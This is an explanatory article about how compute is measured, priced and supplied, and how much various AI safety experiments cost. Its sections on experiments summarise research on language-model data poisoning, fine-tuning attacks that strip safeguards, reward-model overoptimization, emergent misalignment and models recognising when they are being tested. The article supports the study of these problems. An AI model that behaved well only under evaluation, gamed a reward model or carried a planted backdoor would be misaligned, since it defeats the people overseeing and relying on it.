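# Compute and AI safety research: larger experiments or more capable systems?

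## What is compute, and how is it used in AI development and safety research?

Compute is the processing that computer chips do. People who work on artificial intelligence measure it in arithmetic operations when comparing models, in hours of chip time when planning an experiment, and in money when paying for one. AI developers need compute to build and run their systems. Safety researchers, who try to keep those systems from causing serious harm, need much the same chips for much the same operations. This overlap underlies a disagreement in AI safety. Some people think a growing supply of compute will mainly speed up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Others reply that safety research cannot keep pace without more compute.

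### Chips, operations and chip-hours

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips working together in data centers.

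The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays with data up to mid-2021, compares the number of operations in a task to the distance of a trip, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. Most of what follows uses Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the standard of comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists its theoretical speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, using numbers stored in 8 bits. With 16 bits per number, the arithmetic is more precise and the chip runs at about half that speed.

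Cloud companies sell compute by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. The chip performs fewer operations in that hour than its specification suggests. A computer has logic that does the arithmetic, memory that holds the numbers, and connections that carry them back and forth. When the memory or the connections can't keep up, the logic sits idle.

### Training, inference and experiments

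A language model consists of a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. During training, the computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, then shifts every parameter slightly to improve the next prediction. Inference is running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to get answers.

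Experiments use compute for both training and inference. Before a developer starts the final training run of a new model, it makes many trial runs to choose the design, so the compute in the final run, which is the figure people usually compare, can be much less than the compute in the whole project. A safety researcher might train a small model with a deliberate flaw and check whether a detection method finds it, which is mostly training. Or they might put the same ten thousand questions to a finished model under slightly different conditions, which is all inference. Running models for customers is also a large use of compute. It took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

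### What a training run costs

A simple rule gives the compute for training a language model:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. Inference needs only the first two, so a model has used as much compute for inference as for training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on.

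The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text to each other. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only those active parameters.

At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, training a model with 1 billion parameters takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹⁰ = 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP, and training one with 100 billion takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2×10¹² = 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP. The larger model has a hundred times the parameters but needs ten thousand times the compute, because it is also trained on a hundred times as much text. Developers often train small models on far more text than this, which increases the compute in proportion.

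Converting this to chip-hours requires assuming a speed. If the H100s work with 16-bit numbers and reach 40% of their theoretical peak speed, each performs about 400 trillion operations per second, or 1.44×10¹⁸ per hour.

Rental prices vary widely. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, reports on-demand rates from about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. His guide appears on the site of Akash, which also rents out chips, so it is useful to compare his figures with another source. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated in October 2026) lists $5.97 an hour for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance on Amazon's cloud.

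| | 1 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP |
| H100-hours | about 83 | about 833,000 |
| Cost at $3.39 an hour | about $280 | about $2.8 million |
| Cost at $5.97 an hour | about $500 | about $5.0 million |

A doctoral student could train the small model over a long weekend on a single rented chip. The large one would take a thousand chips five weeks. These estimates could be a few times too high or too low. Using 8-bit numbers and running the chips at their theoretical top speed would cut the hours to a fifth, though real training runs fall short of that. But a study rarely consists of one run. Testing ten settings of one ingredient, with three runs of each to rule out luck, requires thirty runs.

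Even the bigger run is a small job for a large developer. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could have used all of that compute for the 100-billion-parameter run, at the speed assumed here, the run would have taken about half an hour.

### How fast the supply is growing

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, used this measure to put the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026.

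Growth figures differ depending on whether they cover the whole stock of chips or only new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. In October 2026, it reported that the capacity chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That compares with growth of roughly six times in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for H100s. An older Epoch AI estimate, that total capacity grew 3.3 times a year from 2022, includes that rush. The most recent figure, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, is 2.6 times in a year. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips reaches buyers.

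These figures are imprecise because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The database also counts chips on delivery, which may be before they are installed. Operations per second are also a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, since that work depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. When Epoch AI accounted for both, it found that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6 times over the year in which raw compute grew 2.6 times. For experiments that mostly run existing models, the supply has probably grown faster than raw compute.

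### What holds the supply back in 2026

Demand has grown even faster. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Epoch AI judges that this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, when a Micron executive described "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. Nearly all leading chips also pass through the factories of one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, and the most complex machines in those factories come from one Dutch supplier, ASML. Chip production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these companies expands.

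Fortune (2026) reported in May that production could not keep up with demand. It said that a new factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and that manufacturers have been reluctant to build more because they would have to cover the cost if demand collapsed.

Electricity is the other constraint. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data center needs roughly twice the power its chips draw, because of cooling and other equipment. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts, about what the state of New York uses at its peak. Chips' computation per watt has improved at about the same rate as their computation per dollar, so each dollar of AI hardware still needs roughly as much power as before, and total demand rises with spending. Where the grid cannot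 supply enough power, chips sit unused in warehouses, though it is unclear how many. There is more direct evidence that memory held back production than that power did.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the shortage pushed the price of an H100 on a one-year contract from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand rentals of all chip types had sold out. At those contract prices, the cost of the 100-billion-parameter run above would have risen from about $1.4 million to $2.0 million, even though the H100 was by then more than three years old. Over a longer period, computation per dollar of chip price has doubled about every two and a half years, but a research group planning next year's experiments may still face rising rents.

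### Safety research and capability research

Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Safety research includes alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. It also includes tests of how dangerous a model could be.

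Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, which a log of chip-hours doesn't show. Suppose a team wants to know how well a model can break into computer networks. It builds a few hundred practice targets, each with an automatic check for success, lets the model try each one fifty times, and finds that the model succeeds far more often when it has longer to work. For the people deciding whether to release the model, this is a measurement of risk. But developers can also use practice targets with automatic checks to train a model to be better at hacking or programming, and the finding about longer attempts is useful to anyone who wants a stronger agent. If colleagues use the results for these purposes, the same chip-hours fit both definitions. Similarly, a project to stop a model from inventing facts may begin as a product improvement and also make the model safer to rely on.

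Any figure for "safety compute" depends partly on which work is labelled as safety. A company can give its safety team more chips and use those chips to speed up its capability work without misleading anyone.

### Two claims about compute

*Transformative AI and Compute* offers the pessimistic "best guess" that compute is not an input people can use to make AI safe, because it varies only in quantity, and more of it can be expected to lead to more capable and potentially unsafe systems. Data and algorithms can vary in other ways, and an algorithm could in principle be designed to understand what people intend. The argument reflects "The Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit growing amounts of computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

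The argument is strong for compute used in a model's final training run, which is what the series mostly means by "compute", but it does not cover every use. When a researcher spends chip time looking for faults in a finished model, that model does not become more capable. Whether the next one does depends on what the researcher finds and who uses the findings.

The opposing claim is that compute is a means to safety. Nobody can rely on a safety method without testing it, which takes training runs and inference. If large models behave in ways that small ones do not, some of those tests have to use large models, and they become more expensive as frontier models advance. On this view, a safety team without chips falls further behind with each new generation of models, however good its ideas are.

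Both claims can be true at once, as a small example makes clear. Assume that a company always gives 5% of its chips to safety research and 45% to capability research, with the other half serving customers, and that its stock grows 2.6 times in a year:

- Year 1: 1,000,000 chips, of which 50,000 for safety and 450,000 for capability.
- Year 2: 2,600,000 chips, of which 130,000 for safety and 1,170,000 for capability.

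The safety team has gained 80,000 chips and can run experiments it couldn't run a year earlier. The capability team has gained 720,000 chips, so it still has nine times as many as the safety team.

Whether the company is safer in the second year depends on how much compute the safety work needs, which the shares don't show. If solving a problem takes a fixed 100,000 chips for a year, growth has given the safety team enough. If the compute needed grows in proportion to the size of the models being studied, the team is no further ahead, despite having 2.6 times as many chips.

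## Which safety experiments need large amounts of compute?

How much compute a safety team needs depends on what it wants to find out. A mathematical argument takes none, and fine-tuning a small model can cost less than a dollar, while a study that trains dozens of models from scratch can cost more than half a million dollars. A team can rely on cheap experiments with small models only if the results also hold for large ones, and the evidence on that is mixed.

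### Theory

Reward models are a good example of what theory can do without compute, and of its limits. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use its score to train language models because collecting human judgments of every answer would be too expensive. But the score is only an estimate of quality, and a language model trained heavily to raise it may stop getting better. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

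Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much of a high score to believe in a simple case. Suppose the score is the true quality of an answer plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero. Then:

expected quality = score × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance (the spread) of true quality and E is the variance of the error. If V and E are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If E is a quarter of V, the expected quality is 3.2.

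Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a better answer on average, so extra training is at worst wasted. But in the same paper's experiments, true quality fell beyond a certain point while the score kept rising, so either real errors don't follow the assumed distribution or something besides noise caused the decline. The derivation required no compute, but finding out that it was incomplete required training a range of models.

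The main cost of theoretical research is salaries. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, created a fund called The Alignment Project for independent research, including work on complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million contribution to the fund and puts typical grants at £50,000 to £1 million, with compute as an optional extra.

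### Fine-tuning existing models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. It takes little compute because someone else has already done the original training. One heavily studied result is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues found this in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, and Turner and colleagues reproduced it the same year in models with about 0.5 billion parameters.

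*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment by training each model once through 5,400 examples of code. If an example is about 500 tokens long, a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 6 × 8×10⁹ × 2.7×10⁶ = 1.3×10¹⁷ FLOP. A single H100 can do that in under six minutes, for about 30 cents. Large models are harder to train, partly because they need so much memory. The largest in the study has 671 billion parameters, and at one byte each, storing them takes nine 80-gigabyte H100s before training starts.

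Most of the work in such a study is measurement. Schreiber and Goldstein gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and had another model grade the completions. Over all models, settings and repeats, they collected more than a million responses. A large sample helps because the measured rate of misalignment can depend on the choice of questions. In the original study, the rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

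Small training runs also let researchers check each other's work. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the rapid recovery reported in earlier work largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers in the training data. Finding this kind of error takes many small runs rather than one large one.

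### Evaluating frontier models

Evaluating a frontier model usually involves no training, but the evaluator can't save money by using a smaller model, since the frontier model is the one being tested. The cost depends on how many tokens the model processes, which varies enormously with the task.

Asking a model short questions costs little. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) asked three fine-tuned models 168 questions, eight times each, and found that 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. Asking a frontier model the same questions eight times each would produce 1,344 answers and cost about $4, if each answer took 300 tokens and the developer charged $10 per million tokens.

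Agents are far more expensive, because an agent works in steps and has to take account of everything it has done so far. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, which ends up 200,000 tokens long. A model that rereads the whole record at every step processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million tokens, and doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Developers avoid much of this repetition by storing intermediate results. At $10 per million tokens, one attempt costs $2 if storage removes all the repetition and about $100 if it removes none.

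A test of hacking ability with 300 practice targets and fifty attempts at each requires 15,000 attempts, which would cost between $30,000 and $1.5 million. The step counts and price behind this estimate are made up for illustration, but costs multiply in the same way whenever researchers test agents on long tasks. Researchers can't easily drop the repeated attempts, because an agent that fails once may succeed on the next try.

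Writing a test can also cost more than running it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite a cost of over $200,000 for making WMDP, a widely used set of questions and texts about hazardous knowledge. When they showed three language models only the answer choices for the biology part, without the questions, all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Finding the flawed questions took only a little inference, but experts are needed to write better ones.

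### Training models from scratch

Some questions are about what a model learns during its original training, and researchers can't answer them with a model that is already trained. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether an open-weight model would be safer if it had never been trained on certain material. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo the safeguards that a developer adds at the end of training. Teaching the model the missing material should be harder than undoing those safeguards.

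To test this, they trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they used a list of 6,178 technical terms to find documents that might contain biology relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder filter ran a small classifier on them and kept the ones it classified as harmless.

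Training each model took 3.14×10²² FLOP, or about 8.3 operations per parameter per token. The usual figure is six, and the difference is mostly because the team saved memory by recomputing intermediate results. Each training run used 128 H100s for about five days, or 15,632 chip-hours. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute. At $3.39 per chip-hour, one model would cost about $53,000. The team's contract for all its training runs was $476,000.

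The unfiltered model answered 43% of the cleaned-up multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 34% to 37% for the filtered models. When the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, filtering lowered accuracy from 36% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had. Each of these fine-tuning attacks used two chips for about 17 hours, hundreds of times less compute than making a model.

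Filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard biology questions, and spent the rest of their budget on filtered versions. Because that budget was limited, they trained only one size of model, so they couldn't see whether filtering works better or worse as models grow.

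Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested data filtering on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using two to eight chips at a time. They removed medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous material, because they couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Filtering worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual medical tokens left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

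Varying the size of the model also settled a question about data poisoning, which is tampering with training text to plant a hidden flaw. The question was whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of the text that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage. If success depends on that percentage, large models are safer, because even a small fraction of their training data is an impractical amount to tamper with. An experiment with one model and one dataset can't distinguish the two possibilities, because any number of documents is also a percentage of the dataset.

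In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. With three levels of poisoning and three repeats of each setup, this made 72 models. The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack stayed about the same at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Adding clean data therefore offers little protection, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

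The 72 models together took about 2.5×10²³ FLOP by the six-operations rule, or 175,000 H100-hours. The nine largest account for roughly 72% of that, and the 27 smallest for about half a percent. Nearly all the money in a study like this goes on extending the range to larger models. Adding nine models with 100 billion parameters would cost about $25 million, at the earlier estimate of $2.8 million each.

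| Work | Model size | Compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving the reward formula (Gao and colleagues) | none | none | salaries |
| Fine-tuning one small model (Schreiber and Goldstein's settings) | 8 billion | 0.1 H100-hours | under $1 |
| Testing an agent on long tasks (made-up example) | frontier | 3 to 150 billion tokens | $30,000 to $1.5 million |
| Training one small model from scratch (Rathi and Radford's largest) | 1.8 billion | 270 H100-hours | $900 |
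| Training one medium model from scratch (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 15,632 H100-hours | $53,000 |
| Training a whole series (Souly and colleagues) | 0.6 to 13 billion | 175,000 H100-hours | $590,000 |

O'Brien and colleagues reported their chip-hours, and the other chip-hour figures are estimates. OpenAI could have trained the 72 models in about six minutes with all the compute it had at the end of 2025.

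### When the series is the experiment

Souly and colleagues needed models of several sizes to choose between two explanations. Gao and colleagues also needed a range of sizes, to plot how far a developer can raise a reward model's score before the answers get worse, and how that point changes as reward models get larger.

Measuring true quality with human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

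They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. In both cases d measures how far the answers have moved from where they started (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gold score R followed these curves:

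best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α is the benefit of optimisation, and β is how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that benefit. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero by d = 5. Halving β doubles both the peak score and the value of d where it occurs.

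The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use a single α for every size and vary only β. Training one model, however large, could not have revealed this trend. With it, a developer can train a few small reward models and predict how much optimisation a larger one can withstand. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, then found that it still fitted when they extended n to 60,000.

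*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the overall shape is better established than the exact equation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for the amount of preference data. A 6-billion-parameter model also may not make the same mistakes as human judges.

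### The argument for using frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need the largest models. It says that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes because of sudden changes that nobody predicted, and that small models could have been enough otherwise. The most serious failures might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods might work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how methods behave as models grow. If a future model is very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

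*The Checklist*, a later essay about Anthropic's strategy, similarly says that safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, and lists a shortage of compute among the things that could go wrong. In its grant announcement, OpenAI says that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wants outsiders to work on ideas that would still matter if today's methods stop working on larger models.

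Both companies sell frontier models, so the argument suits them. It might still be right, and parts of it are open to testing.

### Do results from small models carry over?

The reward-model curves, the poisoning result and the benefit of filtering all held up as models grew, within the range researchers tested. Small models were useful in these studies because the researchers measured things that change gradually. Below some size, though, a model can't do the task well enough for the experiment to be informative. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so badly on medical exam questions, even without filtering, that filtering made no visible difference. The trend showed only in how well the models predicted medical text. Gao and colleagues likewise left out two reward models below 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance.

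Anthropic's claim that some methods work only on large models now looks too strong. One of its examples was Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the results. Anthropic first did this with a model of about 52 billion parameters. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tried it on Llama 3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and cut the success rate of attacks by 40.8%. But the model became less helpful and showed clear signs of collapse, where a model gets worse by training on its own poor output. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) also found benefits in small models, but they varied a lot between types of model.

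In 2023, 8-billion-parameter models may have been too weak for some safety experiments. Developers have since trained small models on much more text, so newer ones can do things that once required a far larger model. Experiments that depend on a model's ability rather than its size can therefore get cheaper over time, even if chip prices don't fall.

Emergent misalignment is better evidence for Anthropic's argument. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open-weight models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. They cite a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger models tended to be less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant. Anyone who extrapolated that trend would have wrongly expected the largest models to be the safest.

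Still, the evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters comes from very few models, and the unpolished "base" version of the 671-billion-parameter model became misaligned in only one of its two runs. The training data matter too. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found no misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, but about 42% when the same model was fine-tuned on medical data. Together with Turner and colleagues' result at 0.5 billion, this suggests that with the right data, researchers can often produce the failure in a small model, which is enough to study how it works. But testing whether a particular dataset is safe for a particular large model requires fine-tuning that model.

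The same goes for remedies, which researchers can only test on models that have the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein, two university researchers, saved copies of each open-weight model during fine-tuning. The 671-billion-parameter model had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have avoided the misalignment. The experiment needed large models, but they didn't have to be the newest, and the researchers didn't have to work at a company that builds them.

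Whether a problem gets better or worse with model size sometimes depends on the task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured how incoherent models' errors are, or roughly how much they vary from one attempt to the next. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were about as coherent or less so, though the data were noisy. Someone who tested only easy questions would conclude that the problem goes away as models get larger.

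Researchers also disagree about how evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, changes with model size. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while someone is checking. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for internal signs of this awareness in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It reported that awareness grows with size along a smooth curve, which would let people forecast it in future models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) then checked 11 models family by family and found that the curve did not hold. In two of the three families, the signal sometimes got weaker as models grew. It also moved from later layers to earlier ones, so a detector built for a small model might check the wrong layers in a large one.

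For this problem, nobody can yet use small models to predict what frontier models will do. Checking directly would take fairly little compute, since it only requires running a finished model and recording what happens inside. But most researchers don't have access to the inside of a frontier model. None of these studies tests Anthropic's main worry, which is that some failures appear only near human ability and so would not show up in small models.

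## What does compute buy in interpretability research?

Recording what happens inside a model takes little more compute than running it, but the recording is only a long list of numbers. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to make these recordings readable with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that can take a lot of compute to train. Larger autoencoders reproduced the numbers more accurately, but it is much less clear that they were more useful. A method from 2026 needs very little compute.

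### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Between layers, it holds its working state as a few thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it can be high for several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers, so each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular mixture of many numbers, and the directions overlap slightly.

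A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover those directions. Researchers take four steps:

1. They run the language model on billions of tokens of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each recording from a few active "features", out of thousands or millions of possible ones.
3. They label a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active.
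4. They test the label, for instance by forcing the feature on and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

In step 2, the autoencoder first calculates how active each feature is. If x is the list of activations, the strength of feature i is:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ. Each feature also has a direction dᵢ, and the autoencoder adds up the active ones to make x̂, an approximate copy of x:

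x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The squared term is the error in the copy, and the rest is a penalty for using features. Suppose λ is 0.1 and every direction has length 1. Activating one more feature at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Most features therefore stay at zero. The largest of the three autoencoders had 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active at a time.

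To test a feature's label, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label matched about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature. They also changed features directly. When they asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, it normally claimed that it had forgotten. When they set a feature for internal conflict to twice its highest recorded strength, Sonnet repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. In another test, suppressing a feature for coding errors led Sonnet to rewrite a faulty program correctly, so such findings might also help capability research. The researchers chose these examples, and the coding result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

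### Where the compute and storage go

An autoencoder with n features, trained on lists of d activations, has about 2 × n × d parameters. By the six-operations rule:

training compute ≈ 12 × n × d × training tokens

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. The version with 9 billion parameters has 3,584 activations between layers, so training an autoencoder with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens takes 12 × 131,072 × 3,584 × 8×10⁹ = 4.5×10¹⁹ FLOP.

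| Work on Gemma 2 | Compute | H100-hours | Cost at $3.39 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens | 1.4×10²⁰ FLOP | 100 | $340 |
| Training one autoencoder with 131,072 features | 4.5×10¹⁹ FLOP | 31 | $110 |
| Producing the whole Gemma Scope collection | over 6.3×10²² FLOP | over 44,000 | over $150,000 |
| Running the model on 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens | 9×10¹⁵ FLOP | 0.006 | 2 cents |

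The figure for the whole collection comes from Lieberum and colleagues' statement that they used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They used Google's own chips, so the H100-hours and dollar amounts are only rough equivalents.

So a single autoencoder takes little compute. The project needed a lot because it covered three places in every layer of two models, plus a few layers of a larger one, at several sizes and levels of sparsity. The team released over 2,000 autoencoders, counting every sparsity level. Even so, the collection took about a quarter as much compute as the 72 models in the data-poisoning study.

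Storage was a bigger problem than that comparison suggests. At four bytes per number, the activations from one place in one layer take up 8×10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or about 115 terabytes. The team saved around 20 pebibytes in total, or roughly 22,500 terabytes. They wanted to retrain autoencoders with different settings, and storing the activations was cheaper than running the language model again each time. But training one autoencoder at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. To keep the chips busy, the team built servers that read the data once and passed it to several training jobs.

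Labelling an autoencoder's features can cost more than training it. Only about 12 million features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder became active in a test on 10 million tokens. If labelling each of those took 2,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens, the bill would be about $240,000. Researchers usually label a sample, or only the features they need. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found it extremely expensive to check with GPT-4 whether explanations were too broad, so they used a much cheaper program that could only recognise simple patterns of words.

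### What larger autoencoders achieved in 2024

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Instead of penalising active features, they kept the k strongest ones for each token and set the rest to zero. Across many smaller autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, the error in the copy followed this formula, where n is the number of features:

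error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is no better than guessing the average activations every time. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to:

error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

This predicts an error of 0.36 with 1 million features and 0.30 with 16 million. An error of 0.20 remains no matter how many features there are, perhaps because some of the activations are unstructured noise.

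The improvement takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of features. Compute is proportional to features times tokens, so it grows as n^1.65, and 16 times as many features take almost 100 times the compute. In this example, that reduces the error by about a sixth. The comparison also favors the larger autoencoder, because having more features to choose from makes copying easier. A smaller study, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found similarly slow improvement for autoencoders trained on numerical summaries of scientific texts. Ten times the compute reduced the error by 22% to 31%, depending on how many features could be active.

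Besides copying activations more accurately, larger autoencoders were generally better at finding known concepts, such as the language of a text, and their features were generally easier to explain with simple word patterns. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the copies from their largest autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. An older measure compares the copy with deleting the activations altogether, which does so much damage that even a poor copy scores well. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on that measure.

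Templeton and colleagues also found that the loss fell smoothly as compute grew, but many of the extra features never became active. These "dead" features made up about 2% of the autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% of the one with 4 million and 65% of the one with 34 million. The largest autoencoder had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many in use. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% by changing the starting weights and adding a loss term that reactivated dead features. Their autoencoder was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more working features. The two companies studied different models, so the comparison is loose, but better technique clearly saved a lot of compute.

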